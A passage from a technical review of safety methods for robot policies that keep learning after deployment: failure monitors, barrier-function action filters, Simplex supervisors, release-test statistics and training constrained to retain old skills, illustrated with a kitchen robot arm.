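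If a team changed the label to "contact with a person", "object dropped" or "force limit exceeded", the same method would predict those events. But they should be much rarer than failed tasks, and SFF needed more than ten runs to improve on real data even though failures were common in it. If one run in a hundred ends in contact, thirty runs will usually contain none.

A failure monitor also has to raise its alarm in time to prevent harm. Jadhav and colleagues count an alarm as early if it comes before the time the shortest successful run took, but the robot may already have dropped a glass by then. In simulation, SAFE often raised its alarm before a person reviewing the video would have intervened, which is closer to what a safety system needs.

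### Learning from the people who step in

Human interventions can provide labels that reflect risk more closely. Jadhav and colleagues describe three related systems, Sirius, Sirius-RM and Sirius-Fleet, that use these interventions to retrain both the policy and its failure predictors between rounds of deployment. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests Sirius-Fleet on several tasks at once. A person takes control when the robot seems about to go wrong, and the system labels the moments just before each takeover as failures. A risky movement can therefore count as a failure even if the task would have succeeded.

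Its monitor uses features from a separate world model rather than from the policy. This world model, trained once and then frozen, turns camera images into features and predicts how they will change. For each task, one predictor estimates whether the upcoming situation resembles those in which people intervened, and another measures how unfamiliar it looks. After each round, the team retrains the policy on the new data and updates both predictors.

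Because the world model is separate from the policy, new policy weights cannot distort the monitor's input as they can with SAFE. But the world model predicts the future from past images, not the policy's planned actions, so if an updated policy moves differently from the same position, the prediction may describe what earlier robots would have done.

The threshold for unfamiliar situations depends on how much help the robot needed. The monitor raises an alarm when a situation lies further from past experience than θ per cent of the validation data, with

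θ = 95.2 − 17.7 e^(−3.2u),

where u is the share of the robot's operation without human control. (The printed formula uses the human share, but that would contradict the text and the plotted curve.) A task with u = 0.2 has a limit at the 86th percentile, and one with u = 0.9 has a limit at the 94th, so a more independent robot triggers fewer alarms.

The experiments covered three rounds, with 12 simulated tasks and 10 on real arms. People supervised the first round continuously and later watched only when the monitor alerted them. Liu and colleagues report that the policy's success rate without human help improved by 13 per cent in simulation and 45 per cent on the real arms. With human help, success stayed above 95 per cent in both settings. The monitor therefore remained useful while the policy changed, at least on slow tasks where an operator could easily correct the robot.

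The study's competing monitors had different designs, and no comparison kept the first Sirius-Fleet monitor unchanged while the policy was updated, so it is unclear how much updating the monitor helped. The adaptive threshold could also make missed problems more common. When the monitor misses a problem, no one is called to intervene, so the system records more independent operation and loosens the threshold further. The missed case also gives the failure predictor no label. Occasionally checking runs without alarms would help break this cycle.

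### Checking plans and progress instead of features

The Sentinel monitor in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) checks both the policy's planned actions and its progress. It needs only successful runs and a written description of the task, not failure labels or internal features. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) presents the fact that it needs no failure data as a main advantage.

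The first check compares overlapping plans. Suppose a policy plans four steps, carries out two and then plans again. The old plan's last two steps cover the same moments as the new plan's first two. If the old plan takes a cup to the left of an obstacle and the new one takes it to the right, the policy may be about to hit the obstacle. Two plans can also differ because the policy has several good options, so Sentinel samples many plans each time and compares their distributions. It adds up the differences over the episode and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit set from successful runs.

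This check can stay accurate in unfamiliar situations that the robot handles well. In a simulated box-closing task with boxes of new sizes, it caught 99 per cent of failures and raised no alarm on 93 per cent of successful runs. Monitors that compared camera features with past successes raised an alarm on every successful run, because the boxes looked different.

A policy can also be consistently wrong, for example by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. The plan comparison caught only 44 per cent of these failures. Sentinel's second check sends a video of the episode so far to a large vision-language model and asks whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two checks caught 93 per cent. On a real robot that pushed a chair, they caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

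Reorganising the policy's features would not affect the plan comparison as long as the actions stay the same. But the comparison's limit is based on successful runs of one policy. An updated policy that switches more often between good plans could exceed that limit without failing, so a team should set the limit again for each version. Agia and colleagues calibrated and tested with the same policy, so they did not measure the effect of an update.

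Results on VLAs are uneven. *SAFE* tested the plan comparison with ten sampled plans on held-out LIBERO tasks, where it ranked failures well for π0-FAST (0.853) but no better than chance for π0 (0.479). Sampling ten plans also made the two policies 2.2 and 1.5 times slower. In later exploratory tests by Jadhav and colleagues, a label-free check of action consistency ranked failures better than SFF on four of the five simulated suites, sometimes only slightly, and worse on the team's own fine-tuned policy. They did not report results for this check on the real-arm switches.

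Forgetting can cause failures that a plan comparison misses. In *Beyond Expert Replay*, a robot told to put its bowl on the stove put it on the cabinet instead, and it may have moved smoothly while doing so. The progress check could detect the mismatch with the instruction, but the vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond. That delay may be acceptable when a bowl is misplaced, but not when an arm told to put away a cup has started a cutting motion.

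## Can a fixed action filter keep a changing policy safe?

An action filter can correct an unsafe command within a single control step. In *VLSA*, the correction took about 0.36 milliseconds. Fine-tuning the policy doesn't change the filter's rule, but the rule relies on a model of the robot and its surroundings, and a new task can make that model wrong.

### The barrier rule

Most such filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which assigns a number to each physical state x of the robot. The number is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands for which

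dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. So h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The rule implies h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), so a robot that starts on the safe side of the limit never crosses it.

Suppose the kitchen arm's gripper is 0.30 m from a resting hand and must stay at least 0.10 m away. Then h = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 m. With α = 2 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 m/s. At 0.15 m from the hand, h is 0.05 m and the limit is 0.1 m/s. A larger α allows a faster approach and later braking.

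Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, write the filter's choice of command as

a_safe = argmin_ã ½ ‖ã − a‖² subject to ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)ã] + αh(x) ≥ 0.

Here a is the policy's command, f(x) describes how the state would change without a command, and g(x) describes the effect of a command. The first term of the constraint is therefore the predicted dh/dt. The filter picks the allowed command ã nearest to a. If the policy commands 0.5 m/s towards the hand and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the first speed to 0.4 m/s and leaves the second unchanged.

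### The same filter after the arm picks up a knife

Now the arm holds a knife whose tip reaches 0.08 m beyond the gripper, towards the hand. The tip is 0.22 m from the hand, so the correct h is 0.12 and the correct speed limit is 0.24 m/s. An unchanged filter still calculates h from the gripper and allows 0.4 m/s.

| | Filter's model (gripper only) | Actual knife tip |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to hand at the start | 0.30 m | 0.22 m |
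| h at the start | 0.20 m | 0.12 m |
| Allowed approach speed | 0.40 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| Closest distance under the unchanged rule | 0.10 m | 0.02 m |

At the highest speed the unchanged filter allows, the knife tip crosses the 0.10 m limit after about 0.46 seconds. It can then come within 0.02 m of the hand while the filter's h is still positive, so the filter would log no violation. The filter fails because the knife task made its model of the robot's shape wrong, not because of forgetting.

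Adding the blade to the shape is a simple fix if somebody knows it is needed. The owners could also have used a larger shape from the start, but a filter that allows for a long knife would keep an empty gripper needlessly far from everything.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee holds only if h measures the real margin, which requires correct shapes and sensing. The functions f and g must also describe how the robot really moves. In every state the robot can reach, the motors must be able to carry out at least one command that satisfies the rule.

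The last condition is the easiest to overlook. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin et al., 2023) calls a function that merely separates safe from unsafe states a "candidate". A candidate is valid only if a permitted command always exists, and the paper notes that many designs ignore motor limits. Its example is a robot with limited acceleration that must not pass a wall. A rule that caps the robot's speed toward the wall at α times its distance from the wall is valid over all distances only if α = 0, which forbids any approach.

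The reason is that the arm may not be able to brake as hard as the filter requires. At the filter's speed limit of αh, the kitchen arm has to slow down at α²h, or 4 × 0.20 = 0.8 m/s². Suppose a later task puts a heavy pan in the gripper and the arm can brake at only 0.3 m/s². From 0.4 m/s, which the filter allows, it needs 0.4² / (2 × 0.3) = 0.27 m to stop but has only 0.20 m, so no command can keep it safe.

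So and colleagues offer a way to build a valid function from an existing policy. Written with positive numbers for safety, it is

H(x) = the smallest margin h that the robot would ever reach if policy π took over in state x.

Wherever H is at least zero, the filter permits π's own command, so the feasibility problem disappears. A filter based on H provably keeps any other policy within these states too. Like a frozen safety critic, H reflects the old policy's behaviour, but here that is useful because a new knife policy may do anything from which the old, careful policy could still recover. However, the old policy must be careful with a knife in the gripper, and the proof covers the exact H, which a trained network only approximates. The tests used a pair of real quadcopters and several simulated systems, including a fighter jet.

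### Filters on vision-language-action models

A barrier function needs shapes and distances, but a VLA receives images, so *VLSA* adds steps to extract the geometry. A vision-language model uses the instruction and a camera image to identify the single most critical obstacle. An object detector locates it in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. The software then fits the smallest ellipsoid around those points and calculates h from the distance between this ellipsoid and a second one around the gripper.

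The test set, SafeLIBERO, adds obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks and has 1,600 simulated episodes. With control of both position and rotation, the filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent. Average task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, partly because the robot less often knocked over objects that then got in its way. On the long tasks, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent.

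*VLSA* proves that the gripper will not collide if the system identifies the obstacle correctly and both ellipsoids enclose the real objects. Even so, 31 per cent of episodes contained a collision. The paper attributes these mainly to the wrong obstacle, the wrong location or an ellipsoid that was too small. One cleaning step discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which could remove a cup's handle. Other collisions involved parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (September 2026) covers several segments of the arm, and *VLPSA* (September 2026) aims to cover the full body.

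The gripper's ellipsoid has a fixed size, with half-lengths of 6, 12 and 11 centimetres, so a knife that sticks out of it causes the error calculated above. New tasks also change what counts as an obstacle. The arm should avoid a loaf while putting away a cup but has to touch it while cutting bread. A vision-language model makes this distinction, and the proof does not cover that model's output.

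Some filters also depend on the policy's internal signals. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes one guided by the VLA's attention. Zhao and colleagues found that a policy's attention can shift when it learns a second task, so such a filter might change with the policy even if nobody edits its rule.

### Safe, but no longer able to finish

When a filter changes a command, the robot ends up somewhere the policy did not intend, often in a situation missing from the policy's training data. *VLSA* reports that the filter could lift the arm to unfamiliar heights, where the policy behaved erratically and never got back to its goal.

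Huang and colleagues measured this on a real Franka arm with two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path. Every policy trained on 200 demonstrations per task. Fifty were ordinary, and the other 150 were either more ordinary ones, varied paths with no obstacle in the way, or detours around an obstacle. The numbers are the percentage of 20 attempts in which the arm finished the task without a collision.

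| VLA and task | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, with filter | Varied paths, with filter | Detours, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 0 | 5 | 65 | 75 |
| π0.5, drawer | 0 | 5 | 75 | 90 |
| GR00T, sponge | 0 | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| GR00T, drawer | 0 | 40 | 70 | 90 |

Without the filter, the arm collided in every attempt, although it still completed the task in 30 to 70 per cent of them. With the filter, it had no collisions in the 240 attempts in the table. Even if all these attempts are comparable, the true collision rate could be as high as about 1 per cent. This is still much better than the result in SafeLIBERO, though the scenes here were simpler.

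But π0.5 trained on ordinary demonstrations finished only one attempt in 20 with the filter on. Demonstrations with varied paths restored most of its ability, even though none showed a blocked path. They also outperformed ordinary demonstrations by at least 20 percentage points in every test with obstacles of new sizes, types and positions. Another type of filter keeps the robot in familiar states by only slowing it along its planned path, but Huang and colleagues note that the robot then cannot go around obstacles.

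The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiment. The proof shows that extra demonstrations bring the training data closer to the states the robot visits under the filter, provided that they are already closer to those states than the ordinary demonstrations are. The proof also relies on these states being fixed, though they depend on the policy and so change with every update.

Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 sponge demonstrations with detours and 100 ordinary drawer demonstrations. On the drawer, the arm finished 65 per cent of attempts safely, compared with 5 per cent after ordinary demonstrations alone. Detours learned on one task can therefore help with another. However, the policy learned both tasks together, so the experiment does not show whether this ability survives later training on ordinary demonstrations. Since plain sequential training erases other skills, a replay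 store should probably include demonstrations with detours. Otherwise, the filter could keep the kitchen arm as safe as before after a policy update, but the arm could lose the ability to reach the cupboard when somebody stands in front of it.

### Filters learned from data

An h for spilling soup is hard to write down, so some researchers train a network to produce it from examples of safe and unsafe states. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) examines what happens outside those examples. A filter may steer the robot into states that are missing from its training data, where its estimate of h may be wrong. The usual solution is to collect new data with the filter running, retrain the filter, and repeat until the data stop changing. Each policy update would restart this process, and some of the data collection could be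 dangerous.

Their alternative trains on a fixed dataset and gives unfamiliar states a low score. The main terms of the training loss make h positive in recorded safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and make it obey the barrier rule. An extra term is the average, over recorded safe states, of

τ ln Σ_v exp(h(x'_v) / τ),

where x'_v is the state that a learned model predicts after a randomly chosen action v. The expression is a smooth version of the maximum. With two predicted states that score 0.5 and 0.1 and τ = 0.1, it equals about 0.502. Minimising it pushes down the highest scores among states that the robot could reach but did not visit in the data.

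In a simulated navigation task with camera images, a policy trained by behaviour cloning collided in 36 per cent of runs. An ordinary learned filter reduced this to 6 per cent and the conservative one to zero. Success fell from 98 per cent to 68 per cent with the ordinary filter and 86 per cent with the conservative one. In Swimmer, a simulated robot with a speed limit, the ordinary filter was less safe than no filter. Across five policies, it raised the average cost from 1.49 to 2.34, while the conservative filter lowered it to 0.59. Tabbara and Sibai suspect that Swimmer took the robot further from the training data. They offer no formal guarantee and did not test a robot arm or any physical robot.

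The extra term covers unfamiliar movements that start from familiar situations, but not a new tool, because the learned model never predicts that a knife will appear in the gripper. Where the term works, it may also block further learning, since a new task consists largely of movements missing from the old data.

### Filters in a learned feature space

Other filters calculate safety from the features of a world model. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses such a filter to avoid failures such as spilling the contents of a bag. A classifier marks which features correspond to a failure. The system then uses the world model to work out which states make failure unavoidable and which actions lead away from those states.

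*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* tested such filters on a real arm whose policy lifts a bag. Without a filter, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled it. With a filter that switches to a safe action near the limit, the arm lifted the bag least but could also move very little along the table. The paper proposes a barrier function instead, so that the correction grows smoothly. Simulating commands in the world model was too slow to compare 50 of them, but a network that scores commands directly could compare thousands in 10 milliseconds.

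These filters depend on what the world model has learned. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that a world model can predict impossible futures in unfamiliar situations. The resulting safety estimates are too optimistic, so the filter can miss even the kinds of failure it was trained to prevent. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) adds that a filter can distinguish only what the world model's features preserve. If a spoon and a knife have the same features, the filter gives them the same safety score. A proof about the features also doesn't automatically apply to the real robot.

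That paper compares three ways to use the safety labels: training a classifier on top of a frozen world model, training a separate safety network that runs beside it, and helping to train the world model itself. In the last case, the planner and the filter share features, so retraining for a new task may also change the filter's scores.

A team may also need to make the filter avoid a new hazard without retraining it. *AnySafe* (2025) takes an image of the situation to avoid and treats states with sufficiently similar features as failures. The owners of the kitchen arm could supply a photograph of a blade next to a hand. But the example images used in training come from the world model's own dataset, so a photograph unlike anything in that dataset may not work.

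### Which command to store for training

If the robot keeps learning while a filter runs, each step has two commands, the one the policy proposed and the one the motors carried out. Suppose the robot is moving a cup to a cupboard and the policy proposes 0.9 m/s towards a person's hand. The filter reduces this to 0.4 m/s, and the cup reaches the cupboard.

If a filter reduces every commanded speed above 0.4 m/s to 0.4 m/s, a policy that proposes 0.9 m/s moves the robot at 0.4 m/s. Storing the proposed speed with the outcome of the slower movement teaches the policy that 0.9 m/s is safe. Every proposal above the limit produces the same movement and reward, so training doesn't favor 0.41 m/s over 0.9 m/s. The policy's proposals can drift further above the limit without affecting its score, and the policy comes to depend on the filter's correction. The stored data are accurate as long as the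 filter doesn't change. Once the robot's owners add a knife to the filter's model, the same proposal produces a different movement, and the old records are wrong.

Storing the corrected command avoids this, because the record describes what happened. However, methods such as PPO assume that the policy chose the recorded action, so they need adjusting when the filter chose it. The policy also learns the filter's errors. If the unchanged filter allows 0.4 m/s with a knife in the gripper, the policy learns to treat this speed as safe, and replay preserves the error in later rounds.

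*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) takes a third approach, keeping unsafe proposals in the training data with a large penalty. This trains the policy to stop making them, but somebody has to choose the size of the penalty, and a badly scaled one can cause failures like Safe EWC's on the simulated arm. For the kitchen arm, the safest log would contain both commands and the version of the filter, so that the owners could correct the records if the filter turned out to be wrong.

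The same question arises in behaviour cloning when a team adds a robot's successful runs to its demonstrations. The next policy learns the detour if the log contains the executed commands, but it learns to move toward the hand if the log contains the policy's outputs. Examples of such detours also helped Huang and colleagues' robots finish their tasks.

The closest evidence on whether a policy learns to depend on its filter comes from tests with the filter switched off. In Huang and colleagues' sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80 per cent of these attempts when trained on varied paths and 65 per cent when trained on detours. With unfamiliar obstacles, the rates were 50 and 35 per cent. These policies needed the filter, but they had not trained with it running, so the results don't show that its corrections made them worse at avoiding collisions.

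### A verified controller as supervisor

A filter adjusts single commands. In the Simplex design, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over completely when a more capable but unverified one gets into trouble. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, apply this to a robot that keeps learning after deployment. The learning policy is the "student" and the verified controller the "teacher". A coordinator switches between them as follows:

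1. Engineers define a safe region, sᵀPs ≤ 1, where s lists deviations such as position and speed errors and the matrix P sets the region's shape.
2. The student controls the robot and learns from its own data.
3. When sᵀPs reaches a threshold ε below 1, the teacher takes over for a fixed number of steps and brings the robot back towards the centre.
4. For those steps, the replay store receives the teacher's action in place of the student's.

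If a single deviation must stay within 20 centimetres and ε = 0.6, the teacher takes over at about 15.5 centimetres, since (15.5/20)² ≈ 0.6. Both controllers run all the time, so the switch causes no delay.

The correction in step 4 needs some arithmetic, because the student's command is the sum of a learned part and a fixed part from a physical model. The store must receive the learned part that would have produced the teacher's command:

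stored learned part = teacher's command − fixed part.

If the teacher commands 0.1 and the fixed part is 0.3, the store records the difference, −0.2. Training then changes only the learned part. It samples the store uniformly, so if takeovers are rare, corrections are also rare in each batch.

Cao and colleagues claim that their system is safe at every stage of learning, even if the student never learns to be safe. They tested it on a simple pole-balancing task and on a real four-legged robot, but not on an arm. The claim depends on the teacher's physical model, and *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* notes that building such a model takes specialist knowledge of the robot. For a kitchen arm, the model would have to include the object in the gripper, so a teacher verified with cups would have to be verified again for knives and pans.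 It would also need a safe action for each case, because backing away is reasonable with a cup but may not be with a knife halfway through a loaf that somebody is holding.

### Barrier functions inside the learner

Barrier functions can also be part of the learning method. Ganie and Jagannathan (2024) use one to train a group of mobile robots in *Online Continual Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Optimal Control of Mobile Robot Formations*. The barrier function handles limits on the robots' states, and a penalty with separate terms for each layer of the network discourages later changes to important weights. They estimate a weight's importance from the error in the network's predictions of future cost. In simulation, performance improved by 35 per cent. Coursey and colleagues object that the tests covered few environments and did not directly measure safety or continual learning.

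Ganie and Jagannathan, in *Safety Aware Continual Reinforcement Learning-Based Output Tracking Control of Nonlinear Continuous-Time*, apply a related method to a two-link robot arm. A barrier is meant to keep the arm's output within a safe set at all times, and a penalty on changes to the policy and the critic preserves what they learned on earlier tasks. Ganie and Jagannathan report 80 per cent better performance than recent methods. This is one of the few combinations of continual learning and barrier functions on an arm, but making a two-link arm follow a set path is far simpler than making an arm handle objects. The performance figure also does not measure how much safety the arm would lose over a long sequence of tasks.

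### Risks that a distance rule misses

Even a filter with a perfect model enforces only the limits written into h. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step robot manipulation, distinguishes four kinds of safety. The table applies them to the kitchen arm with a filter that keeps it a minimum distance from people and obstacles.

| Kind of safety | A failure in the kitchen | Why the distance rule allows it |
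|---|---|---|
| Physical: no harm to people or objects | The knife presses too hard and jams in the loaf | The task requires contact, and h does not include force |
| Procedural: correct order and preconditions | The arm stacks plates on a shelf that is not level | Every movement keeps its distance, and the plates fall later |
| Operational: stopping when autonomy is no longer justified | Grease covers the camera and the arm carries on cutting | The calculated distance still looks large enough |
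| Semantic: hazardous or misunderstood instructions | The arm puts a metal bowl in the microwave | The path is clear, but the robot should have refused the task |

Engineers can define h for other quantities, such as the maximum allowed force minus the measured force, but contact leaves little time to react. Suppose a chopping board resists with 10,000 newtons per metre of compression. A blade pushing into it at 0.1 m/s raises the force by 1,000 newtons per second, or 50 newtons per step of a controller that runs 20 times a second. A filter running at that rate could allow a light touch, and the force could be far above the limit by the next check. Kim and colleagues list weak formal support for contact-rich tasks among the main gaps in the field, and cutting bread is such a task.

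## How should an updated policy be tested before it runs?

A policy update can damage a robot's safe behaviour or make its risk checks unreliable. A team that retrains in discrete steps can check for both problems in a release test before the new version controls the arm. *Who Improves the Robot?*, the October 2026 review of self-improving robots, found mainly results on single components, so how well a complete release test works is still largely unknown.

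### From candidate to release

The review separates accepting an update as the basis for later versions from releasing it for the robot to run under stated conditions. After knife training, the kitchen arm's owners could accept the new policy but release it only for use with a blunt plastic knife and with nobody in reach. These restricted trials would then supply evidence for a wider release.

For the kitchen arm, a release test could run as follows:

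1. The team saves the complete new version: policy weights, command scaling, critic, monitor, alarm threshold, filter and controller settings.
2. Automatic checks confirm that the parts fit together, including units, data formats and timing. They catch cheap mistakes before the arm moves.
3. The arm performs the new task and every earlier one in varied scenes. Testers count successes and incidents separately.
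4. Testers give instructions that the arm should refuse, and repeat the takeover test partway through prohibited tasks.
5. They provoke failures to find out whether each risk check still responds in time.
6. The arm runs under restrictions, with the old version ready to restore.

In step 3, the team can require every previously successful task to stay successful, or it can cap the loss on each one. Doing better than the old version isn't enough if the old version was unsafe. The review also describes the Seldonian framework of 2019, which tests a candidate against stated limits on its behaviour and can return "no solution" when there is too little evidence. In that case, the team would keep the kitchen arm's old policy.

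Step 5 requires failures, which a good policy rarely produces. Testers could provoke them by pushing a dummy hand into the arm's path or handing the robot a greasy cup, then record missed alarms and delays. At 0.4 m/s, an arm whose monitor takes half a second to respond travels 20 centimetres before it begins to brake. Provoked failures also help interpret a drop in alarms after an update, which could mean that the policy has improved or that the monitor has stopped detecting failures. According to the review, raising an alarm threshold merely to reduce interventions can hide declining safety. Leaving human interventions out of the log has a similar effect, because runs that a person rescued then count as the policy's successes.

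The review lists checks to make before reusing old safety evidence. It presents them as its own synthesis, not as experimental findings. The examples here apply them to the kitchen.

| What changed | Example | What to check before reusing old evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | Knife training | Safety costs in old and current conditions, including during training |
| The surroundings | The arm moves to another kitchen | Whether the old evidence covers such kitchens, and whether sensor readings and commands still mean the same |
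| Dynamics or interfaces | A heavier tool or a new camera | Sensing, motor limits, control timing and the state at handover between controllers |
| Monitors or recovery | A retrained failure monitor | Its input features, missed hazards, response delays and whether recovery is still possible |

### How much a clean test proves

If a policy causes an incident in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of completing n trials without an incident is (1 − p)^n. A policy with a 2 per cent incident rate therefore has a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50) of completing 50 trials without one.

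The 95 per cent upper bound reverses this calculation. It is the incident rate at which a clean test would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Trials, all without an incident | 95% upper bound on the incident rate | Chance that a policy with a 2% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 55% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

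A 1 per cent bound on the incident rate still allows an arm that puts away 20 cups a day to have an incident every five days. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an incident, or 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

With one incident, the team needs 473 trials instead of 299 to keep the bound at 1 per cent. It has to choose the number of trials in advance, because testing until the result looks good makes the calculated bound too optimistic.

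The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the arm will work. Three hundred runs with the same cup, lighting and dummy hand provide little evidence of how the arm will behave when a child reaches in from the other side.

Detecting a change between versions takes even more data. If an update doubles the incident rate from 1 to 2 per cent, a team needs about 2,300 trials of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Recording near misses can help because they are more common. If the arm touches the dummy hand in 0.2 per cent of trials but comes too close in 2 per cent, 300 trials will produce on average 0.6 contacts and 6 near misses. The review recommends reporting near misses and both the frequency and severity of violations.

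### The cost of more tasks and updates

Testing ten tasks with 300 trials each takes 3,000 trials, or 100 hours at two minutes per trial. If the owners add the tasks one at a time and retest everything after each update, the total is

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 16,500 trials,

or 550 hours. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks.

The sequence contains 55 tests, and each 95 per cent bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. To be 95 per cent confident that all 55 bounds hold, the team can divide the 5 per cent equally among the tests. Each test then needs 697 clean trials, and the whole sequence needs more than 38,000.

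Pooling the tasks saves trials but can hide a dangerous one, because a low average incident rate doesn't show that every task's rate is low. Suppose the team runs 30 trials of each of ten tasks. If nine tasks are perfectly safe and the knife task has a 5 per cent incident rate, the team still has a 21 per cent chance of seeing no incident in the 300 trials.

A rule that allows no incidents can reject good policies. An arm that has an incident in 0.1 per cent of trials on every task is ten times safer than a 1 per cent limit requires. It would complete 300 trials of one task without an incident 74 per cent of the time, but 300 trials of each of ten tasks only 5 per cent of the time. The team could allow a few minor incidents and run more trials, while treating any risk of serious injury as a reason to stop.

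Repeated testing can let an unsafe update pass by chance. Suppose a team retrains after every failed test, but each new candidate still has a 2 per cent incident rate. If passing requires 50 trials without an incident, the chance that at least one of five candidates passes is about 90 per cent. The review therefore calls for fresh evidence, or a statistical correction, when test results influence which update the team keeps.

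Risk also accumulates over the updates themselves. If V_k is a physical violation in round k and δ_k is a valid upper bound on its probability, then

Pr(at least one violation in K rounds) ≤ δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_K.

If the risk in each round is at most 1 per cent, the total risk over 20 rounds could be as high as 20 per cent. This limit holds even if the rounds are not independent, provided that each round's bound remains valid when earlier results have shaped later updates. The total must include the risk from testing rejected candidates and from recoveries and resets, because an arm can injure someone during a test that it fails.

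To limit the amount of retesting, the review suggests working out which assumptions an update has changed and focusing new trials on those. How much testing this avoids depends on the design of the policy. If the knife skill sits in an add-on that stays switched off during cup tasks, the calculations for cup tasks are unchanged, and the main new risk is that the wrong add-on loads. If knife training changed weights that every task uses, the evidence for every task is in doubt.

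### What simulation can replace

Simulation can provide thousands of inexpensive trials, including ones in which a knife hits a person's hand. It can also start the old and new versions from identical situations. Suppose a team runs both from the same 1,000 starting points. Both versions have an incident from 3 of these points, only the old version from 2, and only the new version from 12. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3 per cent of the time. The team can also replay the 12 new failures to see what went wrong.

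The bound from a simulated test applies only to the simulated world. If the simulator gives every cup a dry handle, 30,000 trials without a failure don't show whether the policy can safely handle greasy ones. *Who Improves the Robot?* notes that physics simulators only approximate contact and dynamics, and that simulated evidence alone does not establish that a physical robot is safe. Learned world models can help screen candidates, but their predictions cannot replace physical evidence.

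For the kitchen arm, the team could use simulation to reject poor candidate policies and find the situations most worth testing. Real trials would still have to cover sensing errors, motor limits, delays and contact. They could also show whether the simulator is accurate. If it predicts one drop in 1,000 runs and the real arm drops three cups in 50, the team has little reason to trust the simulator's other low incident rates.

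### Making each old skill a condition of training

A release test can reject a policy that has lost an old skill, but it can't produce a better policy. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) train the new model under the requirement that it perform at least as well as the old one on every protected task. They call this "model developmental safety" in *A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety*.

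Average performance can rise even when an old skill gets worse, for example when five skills improve by 1 percentage point each and a sixth drops by 4. Li and colleagues score the model by its worst change, so this update scores −4 and fails. This requirement is also stricter than the definition of safe continual reinforcement learning that Coursey and colleagues use, which allows the cost of an old task to rise as long as it stays below a ceiling.

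Let h_k(w) be the new model's loss on old task k minus the old model's loss, where w stands for the network's weights. Training should improve the target task subject to h_k(w) ≤ 0 for every k. In practice, the method minimises

F(w) + (1/m) Σ_k (β/2) · max(h_k(w), 0)²,

where F is the loss on the target task, m is the number of protected tasks and β sets the strength of the penalty. The pull towards restoring task k is proportional to β · max(h_k, 0). With β = 200, a task whose loss has risen by 0.02 gets a factor of 4, and one whose loss has fallen gets 0. Training therefore concentrates on the old skills that are currently getting worse.

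The experiments used CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images with text, to classify weather and scenes in driving photographs. CLIP did not control a robot. The team improved one category at a time and protected four or five others. The table shows accuracy on the target category and, after the comma, how many of five training runs preserved accuracy on every protected category.

| Target | Accuracy before | 100 examples per protected task | 1,000 examples | 4,000 examples |
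|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 10.6% | 93.6%, 2 of 5 | 87.2%, 3 of 5 | 87.2%, 5 of 5 |
| Fog | 39.5% | 57.2%, 0 of 5 | 49.3%, 3 of 5 | 42.8%, 5 of 5 |
| Overcast | 73.6% | 87.9%, 0 of 5 | 78.3%, 1 of 5 | 75.3%, 5 of 5 |

More examples protected the old skills better but generally reduced the gains on the new one. With 4,000 examples per task, the gains for fog and overcast were at most about as large as the spread between runs. The competing methods usually failed to preserve at least one protected category. Dark Experience Replay, which kept refusals intact in language models, preserved all the protected categories in up to 60 per cent of runs in the fog experiment, but when it did, it did not improve the recognition of fog.

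Li and colleagues also trained the model to recognise dressing rooms while protecting 364 other types of scene. Their method preserved accuracy on the protected types. A version that gave each type the same constant penalty lost accuracy on about 30 of them, even when the penalty was very large, and did not improve on dressing rooms.

The word "guaranteed" in the title needs some care. Five successes in five runs are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true success rate of only 55 per cent. The paper's theorem limits how far performance on new data can fall below performance on the stored examples. One part of that margin is

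2 · √( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of examples per protected task and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. For five tasks, 4,000 examples each and δ = 0.05, this part alone is about 0.05. If the loss is the error rate, the theorem allows the true rate to rise by at least 5 percentage points. Reducing this part to 1 point would take about 106,000 examples per task. The measured results were better than this worst case, but the guarantee itself is loose.

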